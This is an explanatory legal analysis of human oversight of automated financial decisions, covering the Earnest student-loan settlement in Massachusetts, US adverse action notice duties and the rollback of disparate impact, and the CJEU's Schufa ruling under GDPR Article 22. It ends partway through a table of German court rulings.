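# Human review of AI in high-stakes financial decisions: what court cases and enforcement actions require

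## How people supervise automated financial decisions, and what a case can prove

Banks, lenders, insurers, brokers and fund managers use software to make or recommend decisions once left to staff, such as who gets a loan, whose account to freeze, which claims to pay, and what to buy and sell. Some of these systems use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data, while others apply a short list of rules written by people. Either way, the firm usually keeps people involved, and "human review" loosely refers to what those people do. Courts and regulators have examined a number of these arrangements closely, mostly after something had gone wrong. Their documents show in some detail what the law expects of a reviewer, though some prove much less than they seem to.

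### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of $15,000. A scoring model uses her income, debts and payment history to calculate a score from 0 to 1,000, with a higher score meaning she is more likely to repay. The lender has chosen a cut-off, say 620, and a band of 30 points on either side of it. The software automatically approves the loan if the score is above 650 and refuses it if the score is below 590. Anything in between goes to a loan officer, with a recommendation to approve if the score is above 620 and to refuse if it is below. The applicant scores 604, so the officer opens a file already marked "refuse".

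He reads it and agrees. The lender now owes her an adverse action notice, which US lenders must send when they refuse an applicant or offer worse terms. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the lender has 30 days to send it and must either give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the federal rule on credit applications, telling her that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. In its official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how it hurt her, and the bureau doubts that giving more than four reasons would help.

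The words "considered or scored" cover the officer's reasons as well as the model's. If he refused the applicant because of a gap in her employment that the model did not use, the gap belongs in the notice, and the lender can only include it if he wrote it down. The lender must also give the real reasons when its model is complex. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a CFPB circular on complex algorithms, warns lenders against ticking the closest item on a sample form when that item was not the real factor.

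People can step in at several points along this chain. The lender could have an officer approve every application before the decision takes effect, which is cautious and slow. This lender reviews exceptions instead. If 550 of every 1,000 applicants score above 650 and 300 score below 590, officers see the remaining 150, and whoever set the width of the band has decided that 850 people get no reviewer at all. (Setting the cut-off is a human decision too, and probably the most consequential one here, but nobody makes it with a particular applicant in mind.)

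After the notice arrives, the applicant can object, for example because one of the debts belongs to somebody with a similar name. A second employee then reopens the file and corrects it. Appeals catch errors that nobody inside the firm would see, but only for applicants who spot the error and write to the firm. The CFPB has described the notice as both a tool for exposing discrimination and a way for consumers to get mistakes corrected.

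Someone can also monitor the system as a whole by tracking approval rates by month and by group, defaults, and complaints. This person never reads the woman's file but may notice that refusals doubled after a software update. That helps only if they can then stop the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes a "stop-the-line" power in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which lets an operator pause the entire system without fear of reprisal. Many banks seem to lack such a power. The figure in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) comes from a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks and so has some interest in the result.

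### In the loop, on the loop, or there in name only

*Human-in-the-loop* means that a decision takes effect only after a person approves it. *Human-on-the-loop* means that the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The applicant with 604 points had a human in the loop, while an applicant with 580 had at most a human on the loop. A lender can therefore truthfully claim to have a human in the loop even if the system decides most customers' applications without a person's approval.

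An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The officer would have overridden the system if he had approved the 604. An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If the officer followed the recommendation in 149 files out of 150, the model may be very good, or he may have accepted its recommendations without checking them. A 40% override rate would not be reassuring either, because the EDPS checklist treats a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly as unfit for use.

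Clicking through is one form of *nominal review*, a human approval given without real examination of the case, or without the power or information to change the result. The law firm DLA Piper has pointed out that this easily arises when a governance document keeps a person "in the loop" but the workflow gives that person little time or information. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example from Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

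The same paper uses four conditions for effective oversight from academic work by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the job. The last condition matters because a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a reason not to check the output, even if the other three conditions are met.

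*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2026), from the French data protection authority (CNIL), also describes the opposite failing, rejecting the system's suggestions on principle, and warns that either can make results worse than the system would produce alone. Automation bias and nominal review can both leave a record of an approval given without thought, but they need different remedies, because more time and authority will help an officer who had neither but may do little for one who trusts the score.

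### How much the software already decides

Financial firms use AI widely for advice but so far give it much less power to act. In October 2026, the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK conduct regulator. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, software that can carry out multi-step tasks. Most firms use these agents to support human decisions. Agents acted within preset rules at 46% of firms, needed human approval for certain actions at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%. No more than 9% of firms expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes within the coming year.

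Those low numbers cover agents, so they probably understate automated decision-making in general. The scoring model in the loan example refuses 300 of every 1,000 applicants without human review, but few firms would call it an agent.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of surveyed firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling and 57% for fraud detection. Business lenders let AI tools score borrowers and draft the loan memo before the bankers meet, often without updating their own rules, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Fully autonomous decisions are rarer. In a poll of 300 bank executives, 10% reported such decisions in credit or risk at scale and 76% expected them within five years, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade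 AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the poll.

The evidence on insurance claims is less specific. In the 2024 edition of the UK survey, covered by Quinn in *Bank of England Survey Finds 75% of FS Firms Now Use AI*, 95% of insurers used AI, but that figure covers every use from drafting emails to refusing claims. Trading firms are the most cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a November 2026 Financial Times story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). That refers to the current generation of AI. Funds have traded on mathematical models for decades, and people are supposed to supervise those models too.

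### Duties that reach AI without mentioning it

Firms and regulators disagree about who should be responsible when an AI system gets a decision wrong. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of industry respondents, whose most common answer was to decide case by case. Existing law is clearer. Most of the cases rest on five duties, all of which fall on the firm and apply whether or not a system is called "AI".

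- **US credit law:** the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex and, through Regulation B, requires the adverse action notice.
- **Payment errors:** the Electronic Fund Transfer Act obliges a US bank to investigate, within fixed deadlines, when a customer reports an error such as an unauthorised transfer.
- **Brokers:** FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep its business within the rules.
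- **Advisers:** under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, investment advisers, including those who manage funds, owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty.
- **Data protection:** Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement.

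A US bank that wrongly refuses a claim gains no exemption by showing that an employee approved the refusal. Under Article 22, however, a human step can take the decision outside the rule altogether, so a firm has a reason to include a person whether or not that person does anything. Regulators are aware of this incentive. The UK has its own version of the article, and draft guidance from its data protection regulator, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), counts a decision as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful. The law firm Slaughter and May stressed in *New ICO guidance on ADM* that the involvement must be active and not tokenistic.

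### Why cases about simple rules count

Several of the systems in these cases did not use machine learning. Bank of America's fraud filter, the subject of a 2022 settlement, worked from a set of flags. A bank that runs a neural network could reasonably ask what it can learn from such a case.

A case can prove quite a lot, because most of these duties concern what happens to the customer. It can show whether the bank investigated a reported error, or whether the reasons in a notice match the factors the lender used. In a circular on lenders' use of new data and advanced technologies, the CFPB (2023) recalled a pledge by several US agencies to protect people whether violations occur through "traditional means or advanced technologies". The circular is only guidance, but the wording of Regulation B leads to the same conclusion. British regulators have taken a similar position. The FCA's *AI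 in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, and LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes the purpose as helping firms apply the existing framework.

The human failures carry over as well, since they need not depend on how sophisticated the software is. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS paper also discusses, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax office data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many approved them without checking them properly because management had set volume targets.

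The inference has limits. The UK draft guidance excludes systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted in *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A British firm may therefore learn little about data protection law from a case about hand-written rules. If a bank had to look beyond the output of a filter whose logic fits on one page, it can hardly do less with a model whose logic nobody can read. But a review that was good enough for the filter may fall well short for the model, which can go wrong in ways no reviewer has listed.

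### What each kind of document proves

A legal document can establish what happened, what the law requires, or both, but people often cite these cases as if every document established both.

A final judgment carries the most weight because the court has heard both sides, resolved the disputed facts and applied the law to them. If it is an appeal court, the courts below it must also follow its interpretation of the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union is a partial exception. When a national court sends it a question, its answer settles what EU law means in every member state, but the national court still decides the facts.

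On points of law, a ruling on a motion to dismiss comes next. In the United States, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a lawsuit before anyone has produced evidence. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach. If the judge lets the case go on, other firms learn that such conduct could be unlawful, but not whether the defendant did it. Newspaper accounts often miss this distinction.

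When a regulator decides a contested case, it has heard evidence and the firm's defence, so its findings of fact deserve much more trust than a plaintiff's allegations. Its view of the law deserves somewhat less trust than a court's, because the agency is often interpreting its own rules and a court may later overturn its decision.

Settlements come last, and they make up most of the American material. A consent order is a binding settlement with a regulator in which the firm usually does not admit the findings. FINRA's version is a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent (AWC). Instead of suing, a state attorney general may accept an assurance of discontinuance, a settlement filed in court in which the firm promises to change its conduct. The account of what employees did comes from the regulator, and in a typical settlement no judge has tested the evidence. The firm may have paid mainly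 to end the matter.

Settlements are often the most useful documents for working out what supervision should look like. A judge can rule that a firm broke the law without saying how it should operate afterwards, but a regulator that settles has to write down what the firm will do from now on. That may include who reviews which decisions, what records they keep and who checks the reviewers. Although the terms bind only the firm that signed, they show other firms what one regulator was willing to accept, knowing the facts of a real system.

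## Earnest, 2025: loan officers who overrode the model without rules

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and to change how it supervises its lending software. The state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced it as a case about AI, and much of it concerns scoring models. The first allegations are that for several years underwriters, the employees who assess loan applications, could depart from the model's score largely as they saw fit.

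The *Assurance of Discontinuance* between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and Earnest contains allegations and no findings. Earnest denies the allegations, denies breaking state or federal law, and signed to avoid "the uncertainty of litigation". The description below of how Earnest's staff acted is therefore the attorney general's account. It is fairly well informed, because the office had investigated the company and refers to internal messages and written policies.

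### From application to interest rate

Earnest makes private student loans and refinances existing ones, and it offered personal loans from 2014 to 2020. Its software generally handled an application in three stages: "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included *knockout rules*, fixed conditions that an applicant had to meet to be eligible. Anyone who failed one was supposed to be refused automatically.

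For applicants who got through, the model's score produced a recommendation to approve or refuse the loan and, for approvals, an interest rate. A loan officer at Earnest who overrode the model could therefore change the rate as well as the decision. On a $60,000 loan over ten years, cutting the rate from 6% to 5% saves the borrower about $3,600 in interest.

When Earnest began refinancing student loans by algorithm, it used a simple scorecard. People chose the variables and weights that they thought would predict default, and each variable added points to the score. The scorecard counts as an "artificial intelligence model" under the settlement, which defines the term to include any algorithmic tool that Earnest uses for automated underwriting decisions.

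### Overrides that nobody recorded

Earnest had a written rule that a senior credit officer or a credit committee must approve any exception to the model's recommendation. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that until 2018, underwriters nonetheless overrode the model at their own discretion when approving, refusing and pricing loans.

The rule specified who could approve an exception, but no written policy specified what would justify one, and underwriters had no practice of recording the exceptions they made. The closest guidance was a five-page appendix of factors to consider, with no policy on how to balance them. An underwriter reviewing an applicant with heavy debts and a perfect payment record could presumably have used it to justify either decision.

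Underwriters relied partly on a theory that certain careers, degrees and jobs predict a high income later. Someone with a job at a top law firm could get a discount even if the score pointed to a higher rate. The theory has some basis, because a new lawyer's current finances are a poor guide to her earnings in five years. But an underwriter can easily apply it to people who remind him of himself, and a lender can check it against repayment records.

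According to the attorney general, some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and a single manual adjustment could push an application across the approval threshold. In internal messages, underwriters were sometimes unsure whether to approve or decline. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying the adjustments. The filing refers only to "some instances" and doesn't give the number of applicants affected.

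Earnest's underwriters had the power to disagree with the software and used it, which is what people usually hope for when they ask for human review. This doesn't look like automation bias. But Earnest had no way to find out whether the disagreements improved its decisions.

Suppose underwriters move 200 applicants from below the cut-off to above it in a year, and 12 of them later default. If 4% of applicants just above the cut-off normally default, the lender would have expected 8 defaults. The difference is too small to prove that the overrides were too generous, but it would justify a closer look. The lender could also check whether the 200 came mostly from one group. It needs a list of the 200 to do either check.

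### Past decisions as training data

Underwriters lost their unrestricted discretion in 2018, but their earlier decisions may have kept influencing Earnest's lending. In 2019 the company launched loans for new borrowers. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest designed the model for this product, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, which the office considers arbitrary and unfair.

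A credit model learns from examples labelled with an answer, most naturally whether the borrower repaid. A lender can instead use its underwriters' decisions as the labels, which is tempting for a new product because student loans can take years to default. But a model trained on those decisions learns whom the underwriters favoured, which may have little to do with who repays.

Suppose 1,000 past applicants fell just short of the cut-off. Half had attended famous universities and half had not, but both groups would have repaid equally well. Underwriters approved 150 of the first group and 50 of the second anyway. The approval rates in the training data are therefore 30% and 10%, so a model trained to match those decisions will score applicants from famous universities higher. The model will look accurate if the lender tests it against the same decisions. Repayment data will not easily reveal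 the mistake either, because the 450 refused applicants in the second group never received loans.

According to the attorney general, Earnest also built its refinancing model on variables that people chose at their discretion, without firm procedures for determining whether those variables predicted default. If so, the model for new loans would have reflected human discretion from two sources, the scorecard and the underwriters who overrode it. The filing gives few technical details, so it is unclear how closely the new model followed the old decisions.

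On this account, an applicant in 2019 could have been refused partly because of an underwriter's hunch in 2016, even though no underwriter would have reviewed her file. An appeal to a human reviewer would have helped only if the reviewer knew where the patterns the model had learned came from. A log of overrides would also have helped, because the people building the new model could have removed those decisions from the training data or at least examined them first.

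### The college variable and the missing certificates

Until 13 September 2017, Earnest's refinancing scorecard used the Cohort Default Rate as one input. This US Department of Education figure measures how often loans associated with a particular college go into default, so an applicant's score depended partly on how other people had repaid. Two applicants with the same salary, debts and payment history could get different rates because they had attended different colleges.

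The attorney general alleges that this had a *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice neutral on its face disadvantaged a legally protected group more than others. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points, which affected approvals and loan terms. The filing does not give the size of the gap.

Under federal rules at the time, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, as the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) recounts. The lender had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. Suppose a scorecard approves 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and the lender defends one variable because it helps predict default. If removing that variable changes the rates to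 59% and 54%, and the scorecard still predicts default just as well, the defence fails.

A lender learns this only by running the comparison. Earnest allegedly never tested its models or certain individual inputs for disparate impact, and never ran fair-lending tests on its underwriters' decisions. In *No AI Law?*, an analysis for the law firm Hudson Cook, Metrey (2025) reads the complaint about the college variable as an objection to the missing test, not to the use of public data. But the filing goes further, alleging a violation each time Earnest used the variable, and the settlement bans both the variable and school rank outright.

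The attorney general also objected to a knockout rule that refused every applicant without at least a green card. Earnest applied it until 30 June 2023 at the prescreen stage, before applicants had submitted a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. Here the attorney general alleged only that the rule "created a risk" of a disparate outcome by national origin. Better control of overrides would not have helped these applicants, because they were refused before any underwriter assessed their credit. Someone needed to review the rule itself. Metrey similarly concludes that a lender's duties apply at every automated stage that determines who advances.

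Earnest had a procedure that might have caught both problems. Its policy required the compliance officer to receive a certification that any new underwriting criterion complied with the company's fair-lending policy. The attorney general alleges that the officer never received a written certification from any employee. As with the rule on senior approval, the company had a sensible human check but carried on without it. A control that depends on employees submitting certifications needs someone to notice when none arrive, and the compliance officer could do that only by learning of new criteria some other way.

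### Refusal notices from a drop-down menu

Earnest owed each refused applicant an adverse action notice with specific reasons. Employees who declined an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu in the company's database. At various times the menu left out educational variables, although the models used the Cohort Default Rate, school rank and type of degree. An employee whose real reason was missing picked another one. A woman refused largely because of her college might have been told that her income was too low, and spent the next year trying to raise it.

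Earnest later deployed a second model to generate the reasons for refusals automatically. It sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to determine, "without insight as to why", what had led the scoring model to refuse the applicant. This comes close to nominal review, because the employee had no information with which to do the task, and a plausible guess would have looked the same in the file as a true reason.

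The CFPB's warning against ticking the closest item on a sample form fits the drop-down menu almost exactly, but the bureau's 2022 and 2023 circulars on refusal notices are no longer in force. The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular in the same mass withdrawal. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* summarises the bureau's reasoning that even lawful guidance should return only if it is necessary to reduce compliance burdens.

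The duty to give true reasons never depended on the circulars. Two months after the withdrawal, Massachusetts based its allegations about the notices on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B themselves. The bureau's 2026 amendments to Regulation B left the section on notices alone, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, its page on the regulation, still lists adverse action among the topics covered. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a new circular of May 2026 that restates the duty, numbered 2026-03. That report is unconfirmed, and it may be a mix-up with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. (The EU approaches the same problem through a right to an explanation.)

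### What Earnest agreed to do

Most of the settlement's terms concern testing, keeping records and naming who is responsible. It does not ban overrides or require a human to review every refusal.

| Subject | What Earnest must do |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Set up an algorithmic oversight team with a chairperson, and let any employee report concerns about bias to it without repercussions |
| Testing | Test underwriting models and knockout rules for fair lending every year, and again after a trigger event |
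| Inventory | List every underwriting model at least annually, with its training algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and test results; list the knockout rules and appoint a steward for them |
| Underwriters | Train them in fair-lending law, review their decisions annually, and control overrides of scores and prices |
| Records | Keep documentation of algorithmic and human underwriting decisions for four years |
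| Refusal notices | Use interpretable models, and be able to validate each reason on every individual notice |
| Reporting | Review its own compliance, correct any failings, and report to the attorney general |

Trigger events may include a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee, and a change in regulatory guidance or industry norms. Earnest has 180 days for the review, 90 more for corrections and 60 more for the report, so the first report could arrive about eleven months after the settlement took effect. Annual reports follow for three years, and the attorney general can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts customers.

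The settlement requires Earnest to have controls to ensure that overrides do not violate anti-discrimination, consumer protection or fair-lending law, but lets it choose them. It sets no maximum override rate and requires no second signature. The record-keeping terms probably matter more. For every application, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the outcome, the price and, if it made the loan, the repayment history. Anyone with access to these records can find the decisions that departed from the model's prediction and see whether any resulting loans were repaid.

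These terms exempt staff who only check identity, income, documents or possible fraud, on the ground that they do not evaluate creditworthiness. The exemption is reasonable but leaves a gap, because an employee who rejects a pay slip may end an application as surely as one who overrides a score.

The requirement to use interpretable models goes further than Regulation B, which governs the reasons a lender gives and leaves the choice of model to the lender. By the dates in the filing, Earnest dropped the college variable from its refinancing model in 2017 and the immigration rule in 2023, both before the settlement, which added only a promise not to bring them back. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), however, presents both changes as results of the settlement.

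### The federal retreat on disparate impact

The allegations about the college variable and the immigration rule rely on disparate impact, a theory the main federal agencies had stopped using in lending within about a year of the settlement. The change began in April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

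The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it now looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In April it published a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

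The CFPB based the change on the wording of the credit statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the bureau finds no language about effects in it. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional committee reports from the 1970s, one of which said courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The bureau no longer considers those reports enough to support disparate-impact liability.

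Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. One objection was that intent is hard to prove when an automated system produces the disparity. The bureau replied that a neutral criterion is still illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a deliberate proxy for race or another protected characteristic. It added that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and so hold back models that expand access to credit. It also said that policy arguments could not change the statute in any case.

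The point about proxies would not help in a case like Earnest's, because the attorney general did not allege that the company chose the Cohort Default Rate to hurt Black or Hispanic applicants. Under the bureau's new reading, a lender that used the variable today without that purpose would not violate the federal Act, even if a test showed that it hurt them.

Courts may read the Act differently, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls the outcome unclear. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two have assumed so without deciding, though the bureau considers the courts' reasoning thin. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development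 corporations sued to stop the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### What the states can still enforce

State law and the Fair Housing Act, which covers residential mortgages, are unchanged. In *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expects the largest effects in areas such as credit cards, car loans and unsecured consumer lending. Private student loans are usually unsecured, so Earnest is among the lenders for whom the federal change matters most.

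American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in September that California's legislature had since passed a bill to let the state step up its enforcement. Colorado has written rules for automated decisions, but Massachusetts did not need any for this case. In April 2024, Campbell had issued an advisory that existing state consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI. Dropping disparate-impact tests would therefore be risky for a national lender unless it also stopped lending in several large states.

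Much of the Earnest case would stand even if disparate impact disappeared everywhere. The allegations about overrides and about Earnest ignoring its own certification policy rest on the Massachusetts law against unfair and deceptive practices. Those about refusal notices rest on that law and on the federal notice requirement. The allegations about the college variable and the immigration rule are the most vulnerable because both depend at least partly on federal credit law. The duty to test is somewhat less vulnerable because, although a legislature or court could remove the reason for it, Earnest has promised to test anyway. The CFPB's rewrite of Regulation B might even count as a change in regulatory guidance, which would trigger an additional test.

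Uncontrolled overrides also remain a risk under federal law. In its revised commentary, the CFPB kept its warning that "disparate treatment could conceivably occur" when a lender combines a scoring system, which generally treats applicants objectively, with individual discretion. Disparate treatment, which is still illegal, means treating someone differently because of race or another protected characteristic. If two similar applicants of different races get different decisions, a lender that never recorded its underwriters' reasons will struggle to show that race was not one of them.

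## Schufa and later European cases: when a human step counts

Earnest had to give a refused applicant accurate reasons whether an underwriter or the model had refused her. In the European Union, whether the refusal was legal can also depend on which of them made it, because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. The leading case on what counts as solely automated concerns Schufa, a German company that produces credit scores but does not lend money.

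### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 gives people a "right", which sounds like something a customer has to claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. In the Schufa judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court listed three conditions that must all hold:

- There is a decision.
- It rests solely on automated processing, which includes *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
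- It has legal effects on that person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Despite the ban, a firm may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises such decisions must provide at least the same safeguards. The court said such a law must also require appropriate statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination.

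Human review before a decision takes effect may therefore take the decision outside Article 22. Review afterwards, at the customer's request, leaves the decision inside the article but helps make it lawful. In the earlier loan example, software alone refused the 300 applicants who scored below 590. The lender would need an exception for all 300 and would have to offer each a human review. If 30 asked for one, its staff would read 30 files instead of 300, which explains why firms prefer to review decisions on request.

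A lender relying on the contract exception may struggle to show that automation was "necessary" if it could have employed more loan officers. In November 2025, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed letting firms automate a decision under this exception even if a person could have made it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The proposal had not become law by August 2026.

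### Why a score can be a decision

Schufa is Germany's largest credit reference agency and holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It sells lenders and other businesses a score that predicts whether a person will pay. Schufa calculates the score by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has.

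In July 2018, a woman known in the court papers as OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a service of the German lender TeamBank. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, Schufa sent TeamBank a score of 85.96%, roughly her estimated chance of repaying, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although Schufa's database contained no missed payments or other negative entries for her.

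OQ asked Schufa for an explanation. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with Schufa in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

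The CJEU ruled against Schufa on 7 December 2023, although the company's argument had some force. The lender makes the decision to refuse a loan, and if TeamBank had granted OQ's, the same score of 85.96% would have done her no harm. But the GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that Schufa's calculation was automated profiling. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself a solely automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

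The court was also worried that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. Schufa would not have to explain its logic to the applicant. The bank might have to, but it could not, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

The court looked only at Schufa when deciding whether the processing was solely automated. A loan officer's review at the bank, however careful, does not make Schufa's calculation any less automatic, but it can reduce the score's effect on the outcome. If the officer approves every applicant with a good score and refuses the rest, the review is nominal and does not change Schufa's legal position.

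A scoring supplier's legal duties therefore depend on what its customers do. Suppose Schufa sells the same score for the same person to two banks. One refuses everybody below 90%, while the other weighs the score against income and savings and often lends anyway. The score is a solely automated decision in the first bank's case and probably just a piece of information in the second's. A supplier that wants to know which rules apply must find out how its customers use the score, and may want to limit that use by contract, but the judgment contains no advice on how to do either.

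### How much reliance is too much

The CJEU set no percentage for "draws strongly". A lender can be badly misled if it judges its reliance on a score by how often its decisions agree with that score.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and the agency's score is too low in 200 of them. The lender refuses 190 of those 200. It also refuses 240 of the other 800, mostly because of low income. Its decisions match the score in 750 cases (190 refusals and 560 approvals), so a manager could truthfully claim that the lender departs from the score a quarter of the time. That claim would not help much, because the Wiesbaden court's finding was about what happens to people with poor scores, and 95% of them get no loan in this example.

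The 95% may exaggerate the score's influence, however, because people with low scores often have low incomes or heavy debts too. The lender can check by rerunning the 190 refused applications with a passing score and everything else unchanged. If 130 applicants still fail, the score made the difference for 60, or 30% of the 200 with low scores. Where loan officers decide, the lender can give them a sample of old files with the score removed and count how many they refuse.

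The score clearly determined the outcome for those 60 people. For the other 130, the lender can argue that it would have refused them anyway under its own criteria. Whether the agency's scoring falls under Article 22 may depend on whether a court examines the lender's general practice or its refusal of one applicant.

The CJEU's reasoning covers a lender that automatically rejects applicants with low scores, but probably not one that approves a third of them and records reasons based on income or assets. Lenders between these two cases can mostly improve their evidence. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* advises them to document the weight they give to the score and to other criteria, and any human involvement. A note that an officer reviewed the file will prove little if the score is the only reason recorded.

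It is also unclear whether a bank may use a score that the agency calculated unlawfully. According to PayTechLaw, most legal writers think the agency's breach does not automatically make the bank's use of the score unlawful. The bank's position is worse if it knew of the breach or shared responsibility for the processing. A bank that commissions a scorecard for its own customers may therefore find it harder to argue that the agency alone is responsible.

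### Courts disagree about what the applicant must prove

Consumers in Germany and Austria have since brought many claims against credit agencies, with mixed results.

| Court | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, May 2024 | An abstract risk that the score would be decisive | Banned automated scoring in the claimant's case |
| Bamberg Regional Court, March 2025 | Businesses' paid use of scores, and letters from banks | Banned it and awarded €1,000 |
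| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | Schufa's central market role, from which the court presumed influence unless Schufa could rebut it | Awarded €3,000 for several violations |
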